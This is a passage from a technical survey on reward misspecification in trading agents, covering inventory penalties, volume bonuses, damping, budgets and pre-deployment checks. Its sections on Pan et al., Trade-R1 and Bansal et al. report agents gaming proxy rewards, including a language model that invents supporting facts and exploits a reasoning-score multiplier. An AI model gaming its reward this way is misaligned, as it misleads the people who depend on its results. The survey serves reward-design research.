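The property in the last row makes a threshold much safer than no penalty. In the example, unless the agent crosses the cutoff, the risk cost per step cannot exceed €20 with a cutoff of 100 units, or 20 cents with a cutoff of 10. The agent will take all the risk that the reward leaves unpenalized, as the first result predicts, but the main theorem's unlimited loss does not follow. A reward based on profit alone has no such limit, and Niu and colleagues' profit-only agent held over 2,000 units on average.

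Goodhart's law can still affect how the designer chooses the cutoff. Suppose a firm's past inventory was spread evenly between −100 and 100 units. The risk cost averaged about €6.70 per step, which the firm found acceptable, so it set the cutoff at 100 units. An agent with weak forecasts then spends its time at the edge of that band, where the cost is €20 per step. Staying within 100 units was a reasonable sign of safety until an agent began to optimise against the cutoff.

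### Three types of misspecification

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort faulty rewards by what is wrong with the formula. They built nine such rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then increased the size of the neural networks and recorded whether the true reward fell.

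| Type | What is wrong | True reward fell | Market-making example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right things, with the wrong relative weights | 1 of 4 | A bonus larger than the rebate |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the one the designer wants | 3 of 4 | Volume in place of market share or liquidity |
| Scope | The right quantity, over too small a range | 1 of 1 | An inventory penalty only above the cutoff |

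The type of misspecification in the volume bonus therefore depends on why the firm added it. If the firm wants rebates, the bonus counts the right thing at the wrong rate, but if it wants market share, no rate is right. Classifying the inventory threshold as a scope problem stretches the definition a little, since Pan and colleagues have in mind limits on where or when something is measured, such as a city that monitors traffic only on its highways. The threshold is similar because the agent that holds 100 units, like a driver who takes side streets, is operating where nobody measures.

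Misweighting did the least harm in these tests, but four cases are too few to rely on. The table lists three of them as harmless, but in one of those, longer training lowered the true reward of a Riverraid agent whose penalty for jerky movement was too small.

### Is a wrong bonus just a wrong price?

An economist might say that Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain these failures. On this view, if the exchange pays no rebate, a 2-cent bonus puts the wrong price on trades, so the agent trades too much, and correcting the price solves the problem.

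This is right for a firm that values volume only for the rebate, because the exchange publishes the correct price for volume. Goodhart's law adds nothing to the analysis in that case.

Goodhart's law is more useful when the designer has to estimate the price. The firm that found €2 of profit with every fill had accurate records and a plausible method, but the correct bonus was zero. Economists would recognise the mistake as confusing correlation with causation, but designers who tune rewards on past results can easily make it.

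For some goals, there is also no single correct bonus per trade. A firm that wants to provide liquidity would reward a fill that a customer needed but not a round trip with itself, whereas a single bonus rewards both equally.

Below the inventory threshold, the reward includes no penalty for the risk that each extra unit adds. The economist's description of this as a missing price is more useful than Goodhart's law because it shows the designer that the reward needs such a penalty.

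### Does stronger optimisation make things worse?

The argument that a more capable agent does more damage starts from a reward that ranks some policies differently from the true objective. A stronger optimiser finds policies that score higher on the reward. Past some point, those policies are worse for the firm, and the argument's last premise is that nobody stops the training in time.

Given the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, the disagreement is almost certain. A stronger optimiser finds higher scores, at least on its training data. The main question is whether those scores come at the firm's expense, and the answer varies from case to case.

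Pan and colleagues' experiments are the best-known evidence that optimizing a reward can lower the true reward even when the two are positively correlated. Five of their nine rewards led larger networks to a lower true reward, and in four of the five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway smoothly. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its journey. In most of the tasks, the reward and the true objective were positively correlated even in the fully trained agents.

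They also found that allowing finer control of the cars lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy about the same. A trading agent's price step could have a similar effect. With a bonus of 0.5 cents, an agent that quotes in whole cents stays at the best half-spread, while one that can quote in fractions moves to 4.5 cents and costs the firm nearly 4% of its profit. But with a slightly larger bonus, the coarser agent costs the firm more, because it cuts its half-spread by a whole cent.

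Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and paired true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often trading agents would fail, but it shows that a decline is not inevitable.

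Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies, described by how often each one takes each action in each state, form a shape with flat faces, like a cut gem. Training first moves through the inside of the shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy is at all similar to the true reward, this raises the true reward too. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

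This suggests stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$, where zero means that they rank every policy the same way. Training should stop at the first step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R_1\rVert.$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected proxy reward, $\eta$ is the list of visit counts that describes a policy, and $\hat R_1$ is the part of the proxy that affects how it ranks policies. The rule stops training when further changes in behaviour add too little proxy reward to guarantee a true gain. It prevented every decline in the experiments, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

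The quoting model shows the same trade-off. If an agent with a bonus of 2 cents starts training with a half-spread of 7 cents and gradually tightens it to 3, the firm's profit rises from €147 an hour to €200 at 5 cents, then falls to zero. Stopping halfway would therefore maximize the firm's profit. With a bonus of only 0.2 cents, training ends at 4.8 cents with a profit of €199, whereas stopping at 6 cents for safety would reduce the profit to €182.

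Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to very capable agents. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences a reward that depends only on outcomes must contain for such an agent to maximise it safely. Under their assumptions, the amount is impractically large, while random behaviour and simple behaviour are both safe.

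Their main theorem relies on the assumption that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. This describes a trading firm poorly, because a firm dislikes losing €101 about as much as losing €100 and can write down most of what it wants in a line or two. They also analyse a version in which the designer's judgement carries over between similar outcomes, and argue that the difficulty remains in complex environments.

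Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. The agent maximises

$$\lambda \times \text{expected proxy reward} \;-\; \text{distance from a safe starting policy},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. However little information the designer can give about the true reward, some proxy and some strength $\lambda$ exist that make the agent better than the starting policy. The result needs only a mild condition, that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others.

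The theorem does not guarantee this for any particular proxy, such as profit plus a volume bonus. In the quoting model, a limited amount of training on the 2-cent bonus helps the firm if the agent starts at a half-spread of 7 cents, but any amount hurts if it starts at 5 cents. Niu and colleagues' imitation of a rule-based teacher works somewhat like the distance term, although its weight shrinks during training.

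### Recent evidence from language-model agents

Newer studies train language models to make business decisions, where the reward is often harder to write than in market making. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days, checking the records and ordering stock each morning. In an early attempt, they trained a model only to reorder onions without running out, and scored each morning's decision separately.

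The score rose on the business used for training, but the value of the whole business over 90 days fell. The researchers give no figure for the drop. They attribute it to the score leaving out how decisions affect one another. Products share delivery trucks with minimum orders, old stock spoils, and every purchase uses cash that the business may need elsewhere. The score encouraged large orders of single items, some of which the warehouse had no room for.

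Rewarding agents for each item they bought did not help, though a designer could easily have expected it to. In 485 runs by nine leading models, the quantity of produce an agent bought was strongly correlated with its profit (a rank correlation of 0.84). Some of that link was causal, because buying more helped when the business needed the stock. When Bansal and colleagues replayed episodes in which two of the models had noted a need for more stock but failed to order it, placing the orders raised the quarter's value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

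Bansal and colleagues then rewarded the profit of the whole quarter, which includes the missing costs. On a business held out for testing, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, while the untrained model lost $5,984. The difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the new reward closed the loophole but did not clearly make the model a better manager.

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to choose shares from daily news summaries. One version was rewarded only for the profit from its choices over the next ten days, relative to a market index and after trading costs. Two others were also rewarded when another model judged that the news supported their reasoning. All three were trained on Chinese shares and tested on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025.

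| Reward | Return, China | Return, US | Hallucination rate, China | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.6% | 16.9% | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 12.6% | 0.225 | 0.141 |
| Profit plus credit for reasoning | 39.4% | 11.4% | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| Profit scaled by quality of reasoning | 37.8% | 15.3% | 0.001 | 0.080 |

Sun and colleagues describe the profit-only result as reward hacking, but whether it is depends on what the firm wants. The profit-only model earned more than the untrained one in the market it was trained for, during months outside its training data, so a firm that traded only Chinese shares and never read the explanations would have no reason to object. The lower American return looks more like overfitting to one market, and none of the trained models beat the untrained one there. The test was also short, at four months.

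The invented facts are better evidence of a faulty reward. Rewarding only profit gave the model no reason to keep its explanations accurate, and they got much worse. As with the inventory threshold, the reward left out something its designers valued.

Sun and colleagues also found a model exploiting a reward for good reasoning. They multiplied profit by the reasoning score, so a low score made a loss smaller. The model's average score was 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. They fixed this by making poor reasoning increase the penalty for a loss.

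### When a better agent trades better

The objection to the pessimistic argument is that most rewards for trading agents contain real profit, which a more capable agent is better at earning. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 cents too high. A precise agent quotes 4.8 cents and earns the firm €199 an hour. An imprecise agent that aims for 4.8 cents but quotes a cent too high half the time and a cent too low the other half earns about €167. Its imprecision costs the firm more than thirty times as much as the bonus does.

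Precision helps even with a bad bonus. At 2 cents, the precise agent breaks even, while the clumsy one loses about €142 an hour, because the firm loses more by quoting a cent too tightly than it saves by quoting a cent too widely. Random errors around the target do not protect the firm from a faulty reward, but stopping the agent's learning before it reaches the target may, as in the early-stopping example.

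Pan and colleagues found a similar case in Riverraid. They rewarded an agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game's score, which players normally raise by shooting. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints along the way, so the true score rose with the proxy. (Some agents did find a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.)

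According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, small improvements in the reward are guaranteed to be real improvements if the reward covers the attributes that currently matter most to the designer and the agent gives up omitted attributes only when it gains something the reward includes. The guarantee holds only near the starting point, because the designer's priorities change as the agent uses up what the reward omits. In the inventory example, it lasts for the first 2.5 units.

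For a volume bonus close to the rebate, better training is therefore more likely to help than to hurt. Giving the agent new actions is more dangerous than making it better at the ones it already has. Where spreads and fees are very low, a bonus that only tightens an agent's quotes when it is limited to resting orders can make churning worthwhile once it can also send market orders.

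## Other ways to write the reward, and what each gives up

### Paying only the real fees and rebates

If the agent's trading bonus exactly matches what the exchange pays the firm, there is no excess to narrow its quotes or make churning worthwhile. On Chi-X's terms, buying 200 shares at €100 with a waiting order and selling them with a market order would cost the agent 20 cents in net fees, so it has no reason to churn.

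The inventory problem remains, because fees don't depend on what the agent holds. No published experiment seems to compare a market maker trained on the real fee schedule with one trained on a larger bonus. Spooner and Savani left fees and rebates to future work.

Removing the bonus also removes an incentive to trade, and an agent trained on profit alone may stop trading altogether. This seems to have happened to Nand and Guney's agent without penalties, which kept earning exactly zero. Nand and Guney suggest it had learned that most trades were unprofitable, but the agent with penalties found profitable trades in the same simulated market.

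The unpenalised agent probably stayed at zero because small changes to its quotes made no difference to its reward. Once its quotes are so far from the market that nobody accepts them, moving them by a cent still brings no trades and no profit, so training has no signal about which direction is better. The penalties can supply one because they depend on the agent's holdings, so an agent with too much inventory or too little cash loses reward at every step until it trades. The unpenalised agent also took about the same number of steps in every episode, as it would if its cash and inventory never changed. But Nand and Guney report no trade counts, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

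Cheridito and Weiss avoid the same trap without rewarding volume. At the start of training, their policy typically puts almost three times as much volume into each kind of order as it keeps out of the market. After training, the agent kept almost none out. Unlike a bonus, the initial policy doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, so it can't make over-trading optimal.

### Charging for every unit held

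Penalizing inventory from the first unit removes the range that a threshold leaves unpenalized. Cheridito and Weiss subtracted 0.01 price steps from the reward at each decision for every lot of inventory (a lot is the smallest tradable quantity). They trained agents with and without this penalty in a simulated order book, in ten-minute sessions with a decision every 30 seconds. The agent could place up to 2 lots at a time in some runs and up to 20 in others.

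In the simplest of the three markets, everyone else trades at random. Another adds tactical traders, who buy when more orders are waiting to buy than to sell, and sell when more are waiting to sell. The hardest market also has strategic traders, who follow a smoothed version of the same signal and so create longer trends. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of profit per session, in price steps and divided by the maximum number of lots. Profit here excludes the charge.

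| Other traders | Lots | With the charge | Without it | Drop in profit | Drop in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 6.03 ± 2.81 | 7.95 ± 8.20 | 24% | 66% |
| Random | 20 | 4.66 ± 1.41 | 5.35 ± 2.39 | 13% | 41% |
| Random and tactical | 2 | 9.11 ± 2.20 | 9.55 ± 3.05 | 5% | 28% |
| Random and tactical | 20 | 5.68 ± 1.03 | 5.72 ± 1.28 | 1% | 20% |
| All three | 2 | 8.55 ± 2.40 | 9.05 ± 3.55 | 6% | 32% |
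| All three | 20 | 4.99 ± 1.07 | 5.16 ± 1.35 | 3% | 21% |

A risk-averse firm would probably accept the lower profit in most of these cases in return for steadier results. The charge was also light. Holding one lot for the whole session costs the agent 0.2 price steps, while selling it at once with a market order usually costs half a step. The agent therefore has good reason to wait for a buyer, and it rarely used market orders. A heavier linear charge can force the wasteful early sales described earlier, or stop the agent from trading. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* reports that very large penalties stopped the agent from trading, so its researchers used trial and error to find weights at which it still traded.

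Cheridito and Weiss conclude that a fixed charge doesn't control inventory well when order flow depends on the state of the book, since it removed less variability in those markets. But those markets also had less variability without the charge. The standard deviation for the two-lot agents was then 3.05 and 3.55, compared with 8.20 among random traders. With the charge, it was between 2.2 and 2.8 in all three markets.

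They suggest trying a charge that adapts to the market. The risk-averse objective used earlier has one, $\tfrac{a}{2}s^2z^2$, which quadruples when the standard deviation of price changes doubles, as long as the designer keeps $s$ up to date. It also avoids the jump from no position to the limit that the linear charge produces. Cheridito and Weiss's agents showed no sign of that jump, perhaps because forecasts in these markets are too brief for an agent to build a large position. Their inventory averaged about zero and typically stayed within one lot of zero for the two-lot agents and within six lots for the 20-lot agents.

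### Giving gains less weight than losses

Spooner and Savani reduced the reward for speculation directly. They tested two damped rewards, in which $\Psi$ is the agent's profit, $z$ its inventory, $\Delta p$ the change in the mid-price and $\eta$ the damping factor:

$$\text{symmetric: } \Psi - \eta z\Delta p, \qquad \text{asymmetric: } \Psi - \max(0,\ \eta z\Delta p).$$

With $\eta = 0.6$, the symmetric and asymmetric rewards both reduce a €10 gain on inventory to €4. The symmetric reward also reduces a €10 loss to €4, while the asymmetric reward leaves the loss unchanged.

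Symmetric damping doesn't discourage speculation much, since any bet with a positive expected profit still has a positive expected reward. Asymmetric damping makes uninformed bets unattractive. If price changes follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average penalty on a position is

$$\frac{\eta\,|z|\,s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\eta\,|z|\,s.$$

On average this is a linear inventory charge that rises with volatility. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $s$ = €2, the charge is about 8 cents per unit at each step. If the agent expects the price to rise by more than about 8.4 cents, every extra unit still adds to its expected reward, so it buys up to its limit. The same arithmetic could explain why Spooner and Savani's HSBC agent moved so sharply from large, one-sided positions to small ones at a factor of around 0.1, if that is roughly where the charge begins to outweigh the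 agent's typical forecast.

The experiments used 2010 data on ten European stocks, with about 120 days for training and 40 later days for testing. Each day's profit was divided by the average market spread, so the figures below give the number of shares on which earning that spread would produce the same profit.

| Strategy for HSBC shares | Daily profit (thousands of spreads) | Average size of position (shares) |
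|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, undamped | −125 ± 1,553 | not given |
| Basic agent, symmetric, $\eta = 0.6$ | −118 ± 2,142 | not given |
| Basic agent, asymmetric, $\eta = 0.6$ | 139 ± 106 | not given |
| Final agent | 154 ± 130 | 104 |
| Fixed quotes | 28 ± 103 | 2,678 |
| Online learning benchmark | 17 ± 225 | 7,330 |

The final agent combined asymmetric damping with a better representation of the market. The basic agents differ only in their rewards, so damping alone accounts for most of the improvement on HSBC.

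The final agent made money on seven of the ten stocks, broke even on one, and lost money on ING and Nokia. Both losses could be due to chance over 40 days. They probably didn't come from large positions, since the agent held on average only 10 shares of ING and 31 of Nokia. Damping has little effect on an agent that loses money on its individual trades.

Asymmetric damping may also discard useful forecasts. On Santander shares, the undamped basic agent made an average daily profit of 396,000 spreads and the asymmetrically damped agent made 58,000, although the undamped agent's profits varied so much that the gap could be luck. The best damping factor also depends on the market. In the simulator used for *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, a factor of 0.1 still left an agent holding almost 3,000 shares.

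### Limits and budgets

Spooner and Savani also set a hard limit of 10,000 shares in either direction. At the limit, the agent may post only orders that would move its position towards zero. This prevents larger positions whatever the reward. But an agent that expects a profit from each extra unit still builds its position up to the limit, as with Lejmi's hard cap.

In the online learning benchmark, apparently under the same limit, average positions ranged from 4,684 to 8,865 shares across the ten stocks. The multi-agent dealer market experiment gives clearer evidence. When the price had a strong upward trend, the agent began each session with no inventory and built it up as fast as it could. With an equally strong downward trend, it was short 16 units on average. Its reward was total profit, so it was rewarded for its behavior in both cases.

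Cheridito and Weiss tested a looser limit that let the agent end the session holding up to half its maximum order size instead of selling everything. This raised average profit by between 4% and 11% across the six settings, with slightly more variability. Part of the gain is an accounting effect, because the reward ignores the cost of selling the leftover lots.

A designer can also set a budget. Constrained optimisation looks for the policy with the highest expected profit whose average cost, such as the squared position, stays within a budget $B$. One common method maximises

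$$E[\text{profit}] - \lambda\,\bigl(E[\text{cost}] - B\bigr),$$

and raises the charge $\lambda$ while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under. The designer then doesn't have to guess the charge.

The agent's behaviour depends on what the budget limits. If it limits the average squared position, the agent's best response to a forecast $m$ is to hold $m/(2\lambda)$ units. The position grows smoothly with the forecast, as the firm would want, but the agent still uses the whole budget. Suppose every forecast is a rise or fall of one cent, for which the firm's best position was 2.5 units in the earlier example. If the budget allows an average squared position of $100^2$, training lowers $\lambda$ until the agent holds 100 units.

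If the agent is instead limited in how often its position may exceed 100 units, it holds 100 units most of the time and goes all the way to the hard limit when its forecasts are strongest. An investor with a value-at-risk limit behaves similarly. Both results come from calculations, not experiments.

### Choosing from a trade-off curve

A firm that doesn't know how much profit it would give up for a smaller inventory can train agents for several trade-offs and then choose. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* does this with two neural networks. One estimates the future profit from each action, and the other estimates the future cost of holding inventory. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

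$$w\,Q_{\text{profit}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{inventory}}.$$

The thesis compares this with a hand-weighted reward, in which a single network learns from the weighted sum of the same two rewards. It tested each method at eleven weights. These are some of the results:

| Weight on profit | Two networks: profit | Two networks: average inventory | Weighted sum: profit | Weighted sum: average inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
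| 1 | 24.0% | −106 | 27.6% | 1,860 |
| 0.9 | 11.8% | −55 | 37.9% | −3,986 |
| 0.8 | 8.8% | 146 | 10.7% | 135 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | −34 | 4.4% | −9 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.4% | 12 |

The thesis concludes that two networks work better. It counts the undominated agents from each method, meaning those for which no other agent does at least as well on both profit and inventory and better on one. Of the 15 undominated agents overall, seven used two networks, six used the weighted sum and two used the adaptive threshold. The thesis also compares the range of outcomes that each method covers. In its table, two networks score well above the weighted sum (9.62 to 8.46), but in its text the two scores are nearly equal (9.71 and 9.56).

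The top row of the table casts doubt on the conclusion. At a weight of 1, the inventory network has no effect on the agent's choices, so both methods train an agent on the same profit reward. But one agent ended up short by 106 shares on average and the other long by 1,860. If equivalent set-ups can differ that much, chance in training could account for many of the other differences. The weighted sum also did better on both measures at weights of 0.8 and 0.5, although average inventory is an imperfect measure of risk.

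The curve of possible outcomes is useful with either method. A firm that wants market share could plot profit against fills in the same way. In the quoting model, going from 100 fills an hour to 165 costs €35 an hour, and managers can decide whether the extra market share is worth that without having to set a bonus before training.

The firm still has to choose the right quantities to plot. The thesis measures inventory in shares, which ignores volatility, and its simulations had no trading costs. Its method also required training a separate agent for each weight.

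A weighted sum can also miss a compromise that the firm would like. Suppose three possible agents earn 0, 4 and 10 with inventories of 0, 5 and 10. None is better than another on both measures, but no choice of weights gives the middle agent the highest score. It beats the first only if the weight on profit is above 5/9, and beats the last only if that weight is below 5/11.

### Treating the reward as evidence

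Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep the written reward but have the agent treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and probably wrote a reward that works well there. If $w^*$ is the true reward, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\beta \times \text{expected true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in training}\bigr),$$

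where $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training remain equally likely if they were equally likely to begin with. The agent draws a sample of likely rewards and plans for the worst of them.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target and keep off the grass. The designer's map contained no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the reward literally crossed lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for some new squares, and the robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which they agreed.

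The method could prevent some churning. Suppose a designer writes a bonus of 6 cents for every share traded and tests it in a simulator that accepts only waiting orders. A bonus for waiting orders alone would have produced the same behaviour there, so the agent can't infer which one the designer intended. Later the agent can also send market orders. In the earlier order book, a round trip in 200 shares using market orders scores €2.80 under the written bonus and −€21.20 under the bonus for waiting orders alone. The agent plans for the worse case, so it doesn't make the trades.

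Inverse reward design would not correct quotes that the volume bonus had already made too narrow in the simulator. The method assumes that the reward worked well there, so it treats the narrow quotes as evidence of what the designer wanted. It helps with conditions that the designer didn't foresee, but a bonus that is simply too large causes harm in familiar conditions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their method must solve a planning problem many times. The results also depend on the baseline against which the robot compares its options. If the baseline is staying at the start, an unsure robot tends to stay there. Using its behaviour in training as the baseline worked best in their tests. For a market maker, these two baselines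 correspond to withdrawing from the market and quoting as before.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan for the worst case. They assume that the written reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true one while a reference policy is acting, and they train against the worst reward that fits. Suppose a new policy scores $E$ standard deviations above the reference policy on the written reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. Its true reward then improves by at least

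$$rE - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2}$$

standard deviations. With $E = 0.5$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, this guarantees an improvement only if $r$ is above about 0.87.

In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The guarantee covers only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. If a firm's existing rules never send market orders, the guarantee would therefore not cover an agent that churns by sending them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning wherever the written reward is likely to be wrong, which requires a good estimate of where that is.

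### Checks before deployment

Before an agent trades real money, the firm can retrain it with each coefficient at several values, including zero, and record the true profit each time. If the bonus is too large, the reward rises while profit falls. Changing one coefficient at a time can miss interactions, such as the one between bonus and penalty in Niu and colleagues' printed results. These tests can also miss a sudden change between two tested values, and they can't reveal a cost that the simulator leaves out.

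A direct test for over-trading is to compare the agent's turnover with that of an agent trained without the bonus. If the bonus is a tenth of the profit per fill, the quoting model predicts about 11% more fills, so a much larger rise may indicate churning. If both rewards omit a fee, both agents will trade too much and the comparison won't show it. The comparison is also useless if the agent trained without the bonus has stopped trading.

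The firm can check whether an agent is exploiting an inventory threshold by plotting how often the agent holds each position and looking for bunching at the threshold. The plot should also mark the hard limit, because an agent with strong forecasts may go straight to it. If the threshold moves, the plot should show inventory as a fraction of the threshold. The check misses an agent with no forecast, whose inventory drifts within the penalty-free band without bunching but still exposes the firm to risk.

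Traders measure adverse selection with markouts. The markout of a purchase is the mid-price a short time later minus the price paid, and the markout of a sale is the price received minus the later mid-price. Cheridito and Weiss measured markouts after 30 seconds for two simple strategies with fixed quotes. With 20 lots quoted at the best prices, the average markout was 0.45 price steps among random traders, 0.26 when tactical traders were added, and −0.06 when strategic traders were added as well. An agent whose bonus leads it to chase bad fills should show a similar decline.

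A better markout doesn't always mean more profit. Quoting one step further from the market doubled the average markout among random traders to 0.90, yet profit fell from 3.84 to 1.48 because the orders filled less often. Measuring markout after 30 seconds can also miss later price reversals, which is probably why the strategy with an average markout of −0.06 still made a small profit over the session.

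None of these checks would reliably reveal spoofing. A detector like the one Byrd trained might help, but a high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing. Cheridito and Weiss's 20-lot agent cancelled 40% of its order volume among random traders and 56% when tactical and strategic traders were also present. They attribute the increase to the agent managing its orders more actively. However, tactical and strategic traders react to the balance of waiting orders, including the agent's own, so some of the cancelled orders may have been profitable because they misled those traders.
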